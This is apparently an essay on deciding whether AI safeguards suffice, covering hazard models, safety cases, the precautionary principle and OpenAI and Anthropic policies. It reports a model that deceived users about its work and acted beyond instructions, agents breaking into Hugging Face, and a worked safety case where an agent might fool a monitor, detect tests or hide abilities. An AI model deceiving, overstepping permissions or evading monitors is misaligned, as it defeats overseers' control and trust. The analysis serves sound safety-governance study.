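The first premise is a very strong claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists several points where events could stop short of catastrophe. Developers might never deploy a dangerous capability, a badly aligned system might lack the permissions to do much, and people might contain a serious failure. Catastrophe could still be likely, but these possibilities make it hard to justify treating it as certain.

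One argument for requiring certainty is that small risks add up over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast to develop AI using a monthly hazard, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it hasn't happened yet. A constant hazard of 0.01 a month gives about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe within a year and 70 per cent within ten years, and the chance approaches certainty in the long run. If the hazard halved every year, the total chance would never exceed about 21 per cent. Eventual failure is certain only if the hazard doesn't shrink fast enough, and people disagree about whether it will.

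Without certainty, the conclusion can change. Suppose a failure now would do harm h and put an end to the danger. A safeguard prevents it, but leaves a chance q of a later failure that does a larger harm H. Leaving aside its other benefits, the safeguard helps if

q < h / H.

If the early failure would kill 10,000 people and the later one a million, the safeguard helps as long as q, the chance of the later failure, is below 1 per cent. If q is 1, as in the first premise, the safeguard can never help, as Cappelen and colleagues concluded. Their conclusion can still hold when q is far below 1. If the later failure would kill all 8 billion people, the safeguard would help only if q were below about one in 800,000.

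This calculation is generous to their argument, because it assumes that an early disaster would put an end to the danger. More realistically, people might carry on, leaving a chance q′ of the later failure. The safeguard then helps if

q − q′ < h / H.

The left-hand side is how much the early disaster would reduce the chance of the later one. Suppose the early disaster would kill 10,000 people, and the later one would kill a million and has a 20 per cent chance of happening if the early one doesn't. An early disaster that cut that chance to 19.5 per cent would save 5,000 lives on average, fewer than it took, but one that cut it to 10 per cent would save 100,000. The case against the safeguard therefore depends on whether disasters make people change what they do.

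*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt this. In its model of a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, a limited disaster makes the competitors think AI is more dangerous but hardly reduces the pressure to deploy first. The disaster could even speed up the race if competitors trust themselves more than their rivals. It changes the outcome only if it leads governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause others. Governments may do so, but the model doesn't estimate how often.

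The closest published debate is about a later paper that Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote with Simon Goldstein. It suggests using AI accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous research. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred find the worry about accident prevention compelling but see serious problems with this strategy. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a huge one might come too late. A deceptive system might give no warning until it was powerful enough to win. It is also doubtful that anyone is morally permitted to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or might not be needed.

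Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) reply in *AI Survival Stories* that they don't propose causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to be ready to use an accident to change policy when one happens. This position is much easier to defend, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to withhold a safeguard.

### Time, warning and smaller losses

The calculations so far count only the failures that a safeguard prevents, but a safeguard can also give its developer time. A filter that holds for six months allows six months of work on a better one, although the delay adds risk if a dangerous model stays in use. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a month, it comes to about 6 per cent over six months. If the risk afterwards would have been 20 per cent, research done in those months has to cut it to about 15 per cent to offset the risk from the delay.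 If it would have been 75 per cent, the figure in an AI Futures Project example for development at full speed, a cut to about 73 per cent would be enough.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, an extra month for research is worth more now than it was then, provided that researchers use it.

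An alarm can be valuable even if it blocks nothing itself. In the example with an expected loss of 20 units, suppose that an alarm goes off before half of all failures and that staff stop 60 per cent of those in time. Together, the alarm and the staff cut the expected loss by 30 per cent, or 6 units a year. The alarm has no value if staff ignore it, so a developer may gain more from training staff to respond than from improving the detector.

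The failures that a safeguard catches are also evidence. A log of blocked requests shows what attackers are trying and which defences they have already beaten. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that dangerous industries can't eliminate mistakes, so they stay safe by preserving ways to report, challenge and recover from them. It recommends that safety reviews ask whether an AI system makes an institution better or worse at correcting its errors. A filter that blocks attacks without reporting them would do poorly by that standard, even with an excellent detection rate.

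Failures that a safeguard catches also weaken the case for allowing early accidents. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne want to use accidents to change policy, and their original proposal, as Sterri and Skjelbred quote it, includes near accidents. A developer that stops a dangerous action and publishes what happened can provide some of the same warning without the deaths. A near miss will probably persuade fewer people than a disaster, but limited failures do sometimes lead to new rules. The Knight Institute's essay gives the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading may have played a part. The crash led to new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading.

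Finally, a safeguard can make a failure less severe. Cutting the yearly chance of a 1,000-unit harm from 2 to 1.2 per cent gives the same expected loss as cutting the harm itself to 600 units. But reducing the harm may be much better if a society could recover from a loss of 600 units but not from one of 1,000. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even a widespread catastrophe may leave enough people, knowledge and working institutions to rebuild. Stocks of medicine and backup power systems make rebuilding more likely and, unlike some safeguards, do little to help an AI system become more powerful before it fails.

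## How to decide whether the safeguards are enough to go ahead

A safeguard can be worth its cost and still leave a system too dangerous to run. In the earlier example, the ordinary filter cut the yearly chance of a 1,000-unit harm from 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent, and it saved more than it cost. But suppose people will accept at most a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a harm that size. Then neither the ordinary filter nor the strict one, which leaves a 0.5 per cent chance, is enough to justify running the system.

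Let p be the chance of the harm without safeguards, r the share of the risk that the safeguards remove, and T the highest chance that people will tolerate. The system should run only if

p × (1 − r) ≤ T.

With p at 2 per cent and T at 0.1 per cent, the safeguards have to remove at least 95 per cent of the risk, whereas the ordinary filter was worth using if it removed more than 15 per cent. A developer with that filter should therefore keep it but find more protection before running the system.

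OpenAI's critics disagree about what T should be for its training runs. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes Sean Heelan's complaint that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks the company should train only if it can guarantee that its models won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. thezvi would accept some interference if OpenAI could pay for all the damage and did.

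### Tolerable risk as a decision rule

One way to decide whether to go ahead is to set a limit on tolerable risk in advance and stop if the residual risk is above it. American and European regulators do this for airliners. Under their guidance, a system failure likely to destroy the aircraft should have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

Regulators based that number on accident records. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind and gave each an equal share of that rate. In a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, each of these failures should therefore happen about once a century.

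Regulators allow milder failures to happen more often than severe ones. The International Civil Aviation Organization sorts risks into five levels of severity and five of probability, and the worst outcomes have to be the rarest. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same approach for AI, where the harms could range from an accident that kills 10 people to humanity's complete loss of control.

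AI companies do not seem to have published a comparable number. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as ways to keep risk at "an acceptable level", a phrase that doesn't specify the level. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do. A model's score on a virology test helps estimate risk, but it doesn't show how many people would try to make a weapon, how many would succeed or how many would die.

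One difficulty is that nobody knows how to estimate such a number well. No practical amount of testing could confirm a one-in-a-billion failure rate, so aircraft engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts, whose design they understand. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no comparable design to work from, because a model's internal structure comes out of training. Even so, a rough limit would be useful. If a company said it would accept a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills thousands, other people could object before it went ahead.

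### How a safety case works

A developer who claims to be under the limit has to give reasons that others can check, and a safety case sets those reasons out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Six British industries were already using safety cases in 2024, when Clymer and colleagues worked out how AI developers might write them.

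To begin a safety case, the developer describes the whole system, including the software and staff around the model, and states where and for how long it will run. The claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe is too vague to test, so the developer lists specific outcomes that must not happen, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. Clymer and colleagues give the example of limiting the chance of catastrophe to 0.1 per cent over the whole period.

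The argument explains why the claim should be true. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond:

- Inability: the robber is an infant. The model is too weak to cause the harm, even with no restrictions.
- Control: the robber is in jail. The model could cause the harm, but the safeguards stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the robber doesn't steal. The model could cause the harm but reliably behaves well.
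- Deference: the head of the security service vouches for the diamond. A credible AI adviser judges the system safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful. In 2024 they could still write that models seemed utterly incapable of causing these outcomes. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the developer of a leading model can hardly argue that its model can't carry out cyberattacks. It has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will behave well, and both claims are harder to test.

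Each step of the argument needs evidence. For an inability argument, testers work out how someone could cause the harm and design safer tasks that require the same skills. They then train the model on those tasks and see whether it still fails. Success proves that the model has the ability, but a model with the ability may still fail because the testers trained it badly or because it hid what it could do. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, which a developer can show if the model also fails at much easier versions of the tasks.

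The developer also has to justify the assumptions the case rests on, such as that nobody will steal the weights or that business customers will obey the terms of service. It then has to check how the parts of the system affect one another, because agents that are harmless alone might be dangerous in a group that can share messages.

Finally, the case should state what would make the developer withdraw it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking a system after release and revoke its certificate if new evidence undermines the case. Users might discover a new jailbreak, for example, or the model might learn something dangerous from its conversations. Anyone who wants to run the system for longer than the original period has to assess it again.

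Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot replace risk modelling, because it doesn't set out every path to harm or estimate how likely and severe each one is. They advise developers to do the modelling first and use it in the safety case. This advice is sound, because a developer could write a persuasive case about three dangers and miss a fourth. But their description is too strong for the 2024 proposal, which defines a safety case partly by an estimated probability and lets developers assign a probability to each step.

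### A short case and its weak points

Suppose a company wants its employees to use a new coding agent for 90 days. Its safety case might look like this.

| Part | What the company writes | What a critic could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the agent breaks into another organisation's systems is below 0.1% | Why leave out damage to the company's own systems? |
| Argument | A break-in needs an attempt, a failure of the network barrier and a failure of the monitor | Could the barrier and the monitor fail together? |
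| Evidence | The agent made no attempts in 10,000 test tasks, testers beat the barrier in 2 of 200 trials, and the monitor missed 1 of 50 staged break-ins | Are 50 trials enough? |
| Assumptions | Employees will give the agent 5,000 tasks, and it will behave as it did in tests | Can the agent tell when it is in a test? |
| Withdrawal | The company will stop if the agent attempts a break-in, if use passes 5,000 tasks or if anyone changes the model | Who would notice an attempt that the monitor missed? |

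The agent made no attempts in 10,000 tasks, so the company can be 95 per cent confident that it makes an attempt in at most about 0.03 per cent of tasks, or 1.5 attempts in 5,000 tasks. The barrier fails 1 per cent of the time and the monitor 2 per cent, so the company multiplies 1.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 and gets 0.03 per cent, well under its limit.

The company used a cautious figure for attempts but not for the monitor's miss rate. One miss in 50 trials is consistent with a true miss rate of about 9 per cent, which would bring the total to about 0.14 per cent and exceed the limit. Multiplying the rates is also doubtful, because an agent clever enough to beat the barrier may also be good at fooling the monitor. If it fooled the monitor half the time, the total would be 0.75 per cent. If the agent also behaved better in tests than in real use, the real figure would be higher still.

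These problems mean that the case doesn't support its claim, but they don't prove that the agent is dangerous. The company could test the barrier and the monitor together or run more trials. It could also start with 650 tasks instead of 5,000, which would bring the total to just under 0.1 per cent even if the monitor missed half the break-ins that got past the barrier.

### OpenAI's rules for training runs

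OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well. Ideally the documents would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a reactor, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

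*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes how OpenAI wants to check the documents. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is personally responsible for the case, and safety counts in performance reviews.

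Under the rules, a run also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

The dissent resembles a proposal by Clymer and colleagues, who want a "risk case" against the system alongside the safety case for it, as in a trial. But they would have outside experts write the risk case, and they want regulators to make sure it gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case. A colleague who writes the dissent knows the system better than an outsider would, but has more to lose by stopping it.

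thezvi approves of the vetoes and would give them to the board and some technical staff as well. He also wants OpenAI to count a dangerous attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would improve a safety case considerably, since the number of attempts is one of the figures that the estimate depends on. He doubts that the whole list would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

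The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but internal ones only in some cases. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision to let employees or the public use a model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

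A rule for stopping is useful only if people follow it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI told staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Yet in the 20 September incident, the training job ran for two and a half hours after someone began investigating. Either the rule didn't apply to that job, staff misjudged the alert, or they didn't follow the rule.

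### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It removed that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer.

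That could be true, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards are adequate. A company in a close race could now find its own safeguards inadequate and continue because others would. A promise to pause is also most valuable when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is in a close race. The publication Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

Companies will evidently still pause sometimes, but no outsider can make them do so. OpenAI halted work on its most capable models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, and says it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the start of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

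### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September it cancelled the release planned for October, less than a month after it had begun to release GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its instructions, going ahead without permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

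This shows that a safety review at OpenAI can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that the company would give up a model it badly wanted to sell. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI also hopes to train later models from the same base.

Jain's reasons also included a comparison between the model and its predecessor. This standard is easy to apply because the company can run the same tests on both models, but it doesn't establish that the predecessor was safe enough. If each model only had to be as well behaved as the one before, the risk could still rise, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves.

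By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed an industry-wide standard under which each company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a set level of capability. The levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At the first level, the main test would be whether people could still monitor the model. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist concedes that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories.

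### When the company is its own judge

A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to find the safeguards sufficient. It chooses the dangers to consider, the tests to run and the limit to apply, so it can reach that conclusion without anyone lying. Something similar happened with a British Nimrod patrol plane that crashed in 2006, killing 14 people. The plane had a safety case, a written argument that it was safe, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people responsible for the case had already assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years. He wanted "risk cases" instead, so that people would look for ways the aircraft could fail.

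David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and oversaw them for 12 major launches, resigned around the start of October and wrote an essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that OpenAI's approach begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He objects to what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues there had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

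Robinson wants AI companies to hire such people and to run their laboratories more like nuclear plants or busy airports. But he thinks more capable models also need new science, because nobody yet knows how to make sure they behave well when unobserved. If he is right, better procedures alone could show that there was no sound case for those models, but could not produce one.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Its record since July partly supports this, although most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong. thezvi quotes another employee, known as roon, who defends iterative deployment as the way people learned that further progress might be too dangerous. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial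 and correct". Achiam's agreement makes it harder to dismiss Robinson's account as a former employee's complaint.

The usual reply to this objection is outside audit. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, auditors should have enough access to verify a safety case. Four assessors signed agreements on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether hard tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A sound argument that the models are trustworthy would need good answers to all four questions.

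The terms limit what the public will learn. According to thezvi, OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which at least shows readers where information is missing.

An audit also depends on employees who feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, and Mint reports that the company said they had breached its policies on sensitive information. One of the three had helped lead the safety case programme, and another had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and warn that their former colleagues are now afraid to work openly with outsiders. They are defending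 their own conduct, but the fear they describe is plausible whoever was right about the dismissals.

An independent audit can still be poor. The Nimrod inquiry also criticised the company that had served as independent adviser on the safety case. Even a good auditor may have no power to stop the work. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company's own executives hold the vetoes, so an assessor who found a safety case inadequate could report this but not halt the run.

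Touzet and colleagues suggest taking the final decision away from the developer. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with a limit set in advance before allowing a release. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do. Someone would still have to choose the limit under such a law. Touzet and colleagues leave that to policymakers, because a risk model cannot calculate how much risk a society should accept.

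## When to act before a danger is established

A limit on tolerable risk doesn't settle a decision if some estimates of the risk fall below it and others far above. A developer then has to choose before anyone knows how large the danger is, or whether it exists.

Prevention deals with an established danger. Asbestos is known to cause cancer, so a builder who removes it is practising prevention. A factory owner who kept asbestos dust out of the air in 1900, when there was little more than suspicion that it was harmful, would have been taking a precaution. The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) covers both cases. Principle 14 asks states to stop the transfer to other countries of substances that "are found to be harmful to human health". Principle 15 deals with damage that scientists have not yet confirmed.

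When people consider a precaution, they disagree about the probability of harm, so two careful people can do the same calculation and get opposite answers. Learning more about that probability can therefore be worth as much as a safeguard.

### Two versions of the precautionary principle

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is the best-known statement of the precautionary principle. Under it, states should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, refers to this approach in its objective, as the Convention on Biological Diversity's training material explains.

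This is a weak form of the principle because it rules out only one excuse. A government could still decline to act because a measure costs too much or because the damage would be minor and easy to reverse. Principle 15 also does not specify how much evidence makes something a threat.

A stronger form appears in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which scientists, lawyers and environmental activists wrote at a meeting in Wisconsin. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity. Suppose tests on a new pesticide are inconclusive. The weak form allows a regulator to restrict the pesticide anyway, while the strong form bars the manufacturer from selling it until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe. Since nobody can prove the absence of all risk, someone has to decide how much proof is enough under the strong form.

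### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict drug testing, for example, keeps harmful medicines off the market, but patients may die waiting for a good one. A regulator that must not create a risk without proof of safety can therefore neither approve the drug nor withhold it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks. They tend to notice risks that come easily to mind, and they fear losing what they have more than they regret missing a benefit.

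AI models that find security flaws fit his objection well. In November 2026 OpenAI released one, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. The company's researchers had already used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. An attacker with the model could exploit flaws like these, but if defenders don't have it, the flaws may stay open until someone else finds them. OpenAI could not prove that either releasing or withholding the model was safe.

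A defender of the strong form of the precautionary principle could answer that it applies only to people who create risks, and that a company creates no risk by withholding a model. This removes the contradiction, but a regulator who followed the principle would then have to ignore everyone harmed by the delay. Sunstein considers the weak form sensible.

### Catastrophes and proportionate measures

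One way to rescue the principle is to apply it only to catastrophes. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when they have no reliable probabilities, care fairly little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The outcomes must also be realistic, or anyone could block anything by imagining a disaster. When only one option could lead to catastrophe, this version does not forbid every option.

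OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly limits the company's precautions to "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company tracks a danger closely only if it can identify a path by which AI could cause such harm and can measure the relevant abilities. The harm must also be new, in that nobody could cause it on that scale or at that cost without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

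Restricting precaution to catastrophes doesn't help when either choice could lead to one. A model that is good at biology might help a terrorist make a pathogen, or help a laboratory develop a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic. It would be hard to argue that people should care little about the second possibility.

Another reply is that precautions must be proportionate. The European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle takes this position, asking officials to examine costs and benefits and to review measures when new data come in. The philosopher Daniel Steel makes the idea more precise in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires that a precaution not be ruled out by the same version of the principle that justifies it, and that people choose the least costly precaution that passes this test. A ban on the biology model would fail if losing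 a vaccine were as plausible a cause of mass death as misuse of the model. Requiring users to prove their identity would probably pass, since the vaccine laboratory could still get access.

These replies answer Sunstein's charge of contradiction, but they leave much of the decision to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The principle is still useful when people can't agree on the probabilities.

### When the estimates disagree

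Suppose a delay costs 10 units and would avert a harm of 1,000 units. If p is the probability of the harm, the delay pays when

p × 1,000 > 10,

which means when p is above 1 per cent. Now suppose that experts' estimates run from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent. On the lowest estimate, the developer spends 10 units to save 1. On the highest, it spends 10 to save 50. The decision depends on what the developer does with the disagreement.

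| Rule | Probability used | Expected loss without the delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead unless the danger is proven | 0.1% | 1 | Go ahead |
| Take the geometric mean of the extremes | 0.7% | 7 | Go ahead |
| Take the ordinary average of the extremes | 2.55% | 25.5 | Delay |
| Delay unless safety is proven | 5% | 50 | Delay |

The developer could also choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. If it delays and the lowest estimate was right, it has wasted 9 units. If it goes ahead and the highest estimate was right, it is 40 units worse off than if it had delayed. This rule favours the delay. A rule based only on the worst outcome, ignoring probability, also favours the delay, but it would do so even if every expert put the danger at one in a billion.

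None of these rules is obviously the right one. A company that chooses its rule after seeing the estimates can pick one that gives the answer it wants, so it should choose beforehand.

The 1 per cent threshold also depends on the delay being effective and short. If the delay had only a one in five chance of averting the harm, the threshold would rise to 5 per cent, and even the most worried expert would see no gain from delaying. If the delay worked but cost 10 units a month and had to last six months, the threshold would be 6 per cent.

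### What a delay can teach

A delay can be worthwhile even if it prevents nothing, because it gives people time to learn how large the danger is. Suppose the developer thinks the 0.1 and 5 per cent estimates are equally likely to be right. Without further evidence, it should take the precaution and lose 10 units, since going ahead has an expected loss of 25.5.

A perfect test would improve on this. Half the time it would show that the danger is small, and the developer could go ahead with an expected loss of only 1 unit. The rest of the time the developer would take the precaution and lose 10 units. The average loss is 5.5 units, so it would be worth spending up to 4.5 units on the test, including any loss from waiting for the result.

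A less accurate test can quickly lose this value. If it is wrong one time in ten, a reassuring result lowers the chance of harm to 0.59 per cent, which is low enough to go ahead, and the test is worth about 2 units. If it is wrong one time in five, a reassuring result lowers the chance only to 1.08 per cent, which is still above the threshold. The test is then worth nothing, because the developer would take the precaution whatever the result.

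### Bengio and his opponents

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, argues for precaution in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He says that companies are racing to build AI that matches or exceeds human experts, and that nobody knows how to make sure it would behave as its developers intend. He considers some possible outcomes, such as human extinction, so bad that people should make sure their probability is "infinitesimal". He therefore wants very strong evidence from anyone who concludes that there is nothing to worry about, and he finds that their arguments usually fall far short.

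Bengio argues against waiting until the danger is closer, because laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place and nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. To those who fear losing AI's benefits, he replies that a medical breakthrough that doubled life expectancy would not be worth much if it came with a risk of everyone dying, and that he would prefer to find the cure for cancer a bit later. He also points out that the companies racing to build AI would collect the profits while everyone else shared the risk.

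Bengio is too quick to say that "scientific decision theory" leads to the precautionary principle. In the invented example, the experts' disagreement led to a delay under some reasonable rules but not under others. A delay could also postpone a cure for cancer. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so a year's delay could mean up to that many more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so, counting only people alive now, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about one in 800. Many people who worry about AI would accept that a well-used year could do that, but Bengio doesn't show that it would.

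Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field who has often debated Bengio, doubts that people can do useful safety work so early. In May 2024 he wrote on X that the urgency about controlling superhuman AI was like demanding safe jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet engine. This argument bears on the value of a delay, since waiting won't teach anyone much if nobody can yet build the system that needs testing.

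LeCun's comparison is now weaker for cyberattacks, because the models exist and people can study them. It may still apply to systems far more advanced than today's. Even then, it is a reason to postpone some technical research, and it doesn't address Bengio's point that laws take years to write.

In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. For example, letting only a few companies build powerful models would concentrate power in those companies. They prefer measures that make society more resilient and would be useful either way, such as better cyberdefence. Bengio could accept most of these. The main dispute is over restrictions on development, which could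 do a lot of harm if Bengio is wrong about the danger but may be the only thing that works if he is right.

### What a precaution needs

The invented example shows what any precaution needs. People have to agree in advance on the level of evidence that will trigger it, or they may adjust the standard to suit the decision they already prefer. The response has to be proportionate, since a delay can be too burdensome to justify even on the most pessimistic estimate of the danger. Someone has to be gathering evidence that could change the decision. The precaution also needs a condition for ending it, because its burdens build up over time.

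OpenAI and Anthropic have written precautions into their rules for releasing models. These rules are more specific about what triggers a precaution than about when it ends.

### OpenAI's "High" models

OpenAI's framework has two main levels of dangerous ability. A "High" model would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model would create a danger with no ready precedent, and it needs adequate safeguards even during development. OpenAI starts work on the safeguards when a model appears likely to reach either level, without waiting for a formal finding that it has.

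In July 2025 the company applied this to ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model on ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The model got four right, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the model could substantially help people with laboratory experience. But they said beginners would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

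OpenAI's previous models were already close to the threshold, and it based its decision on the possibility that several improvements could together carry a model across, even if each one looked minor. This is a good reason to act early, because a company that asked only whether each model was much more dangerous than the last might never stop.

According to Fortune (2025), the response included training the model to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. The framework also calls for strong security controls. A critical review of the release, *ChatGPT Agent*, objects that the standard for these controls is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

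The trigger was clearer for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, which cover finding and exploiting security flaws, doing so consistently, and carrying out a whole attack on a simulated network. OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for example, have no defenders watching for intruders. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High.

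A clear trigger can still depend on small differences. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough to meet the threshold. It scored 87 per cent on the consistency test, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. This doesn't make the precaution unreasonable, because any threshold will have models just on either side of it, but the older model, which didn't have the extra safeguards, may have been nearly as dangerous.

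A company can treat a model as High without having found that it is High, but this difference is easy to miss. Sam Altman posted that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), while OpenAI's own document said the company couldn't be certain. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was also unsure how Anthropic distinguishes a model that has reached a level from one it treats as if it had.

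### Astra and the "Critical" level

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was still developing. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert judgement and tests run over the previous few days.

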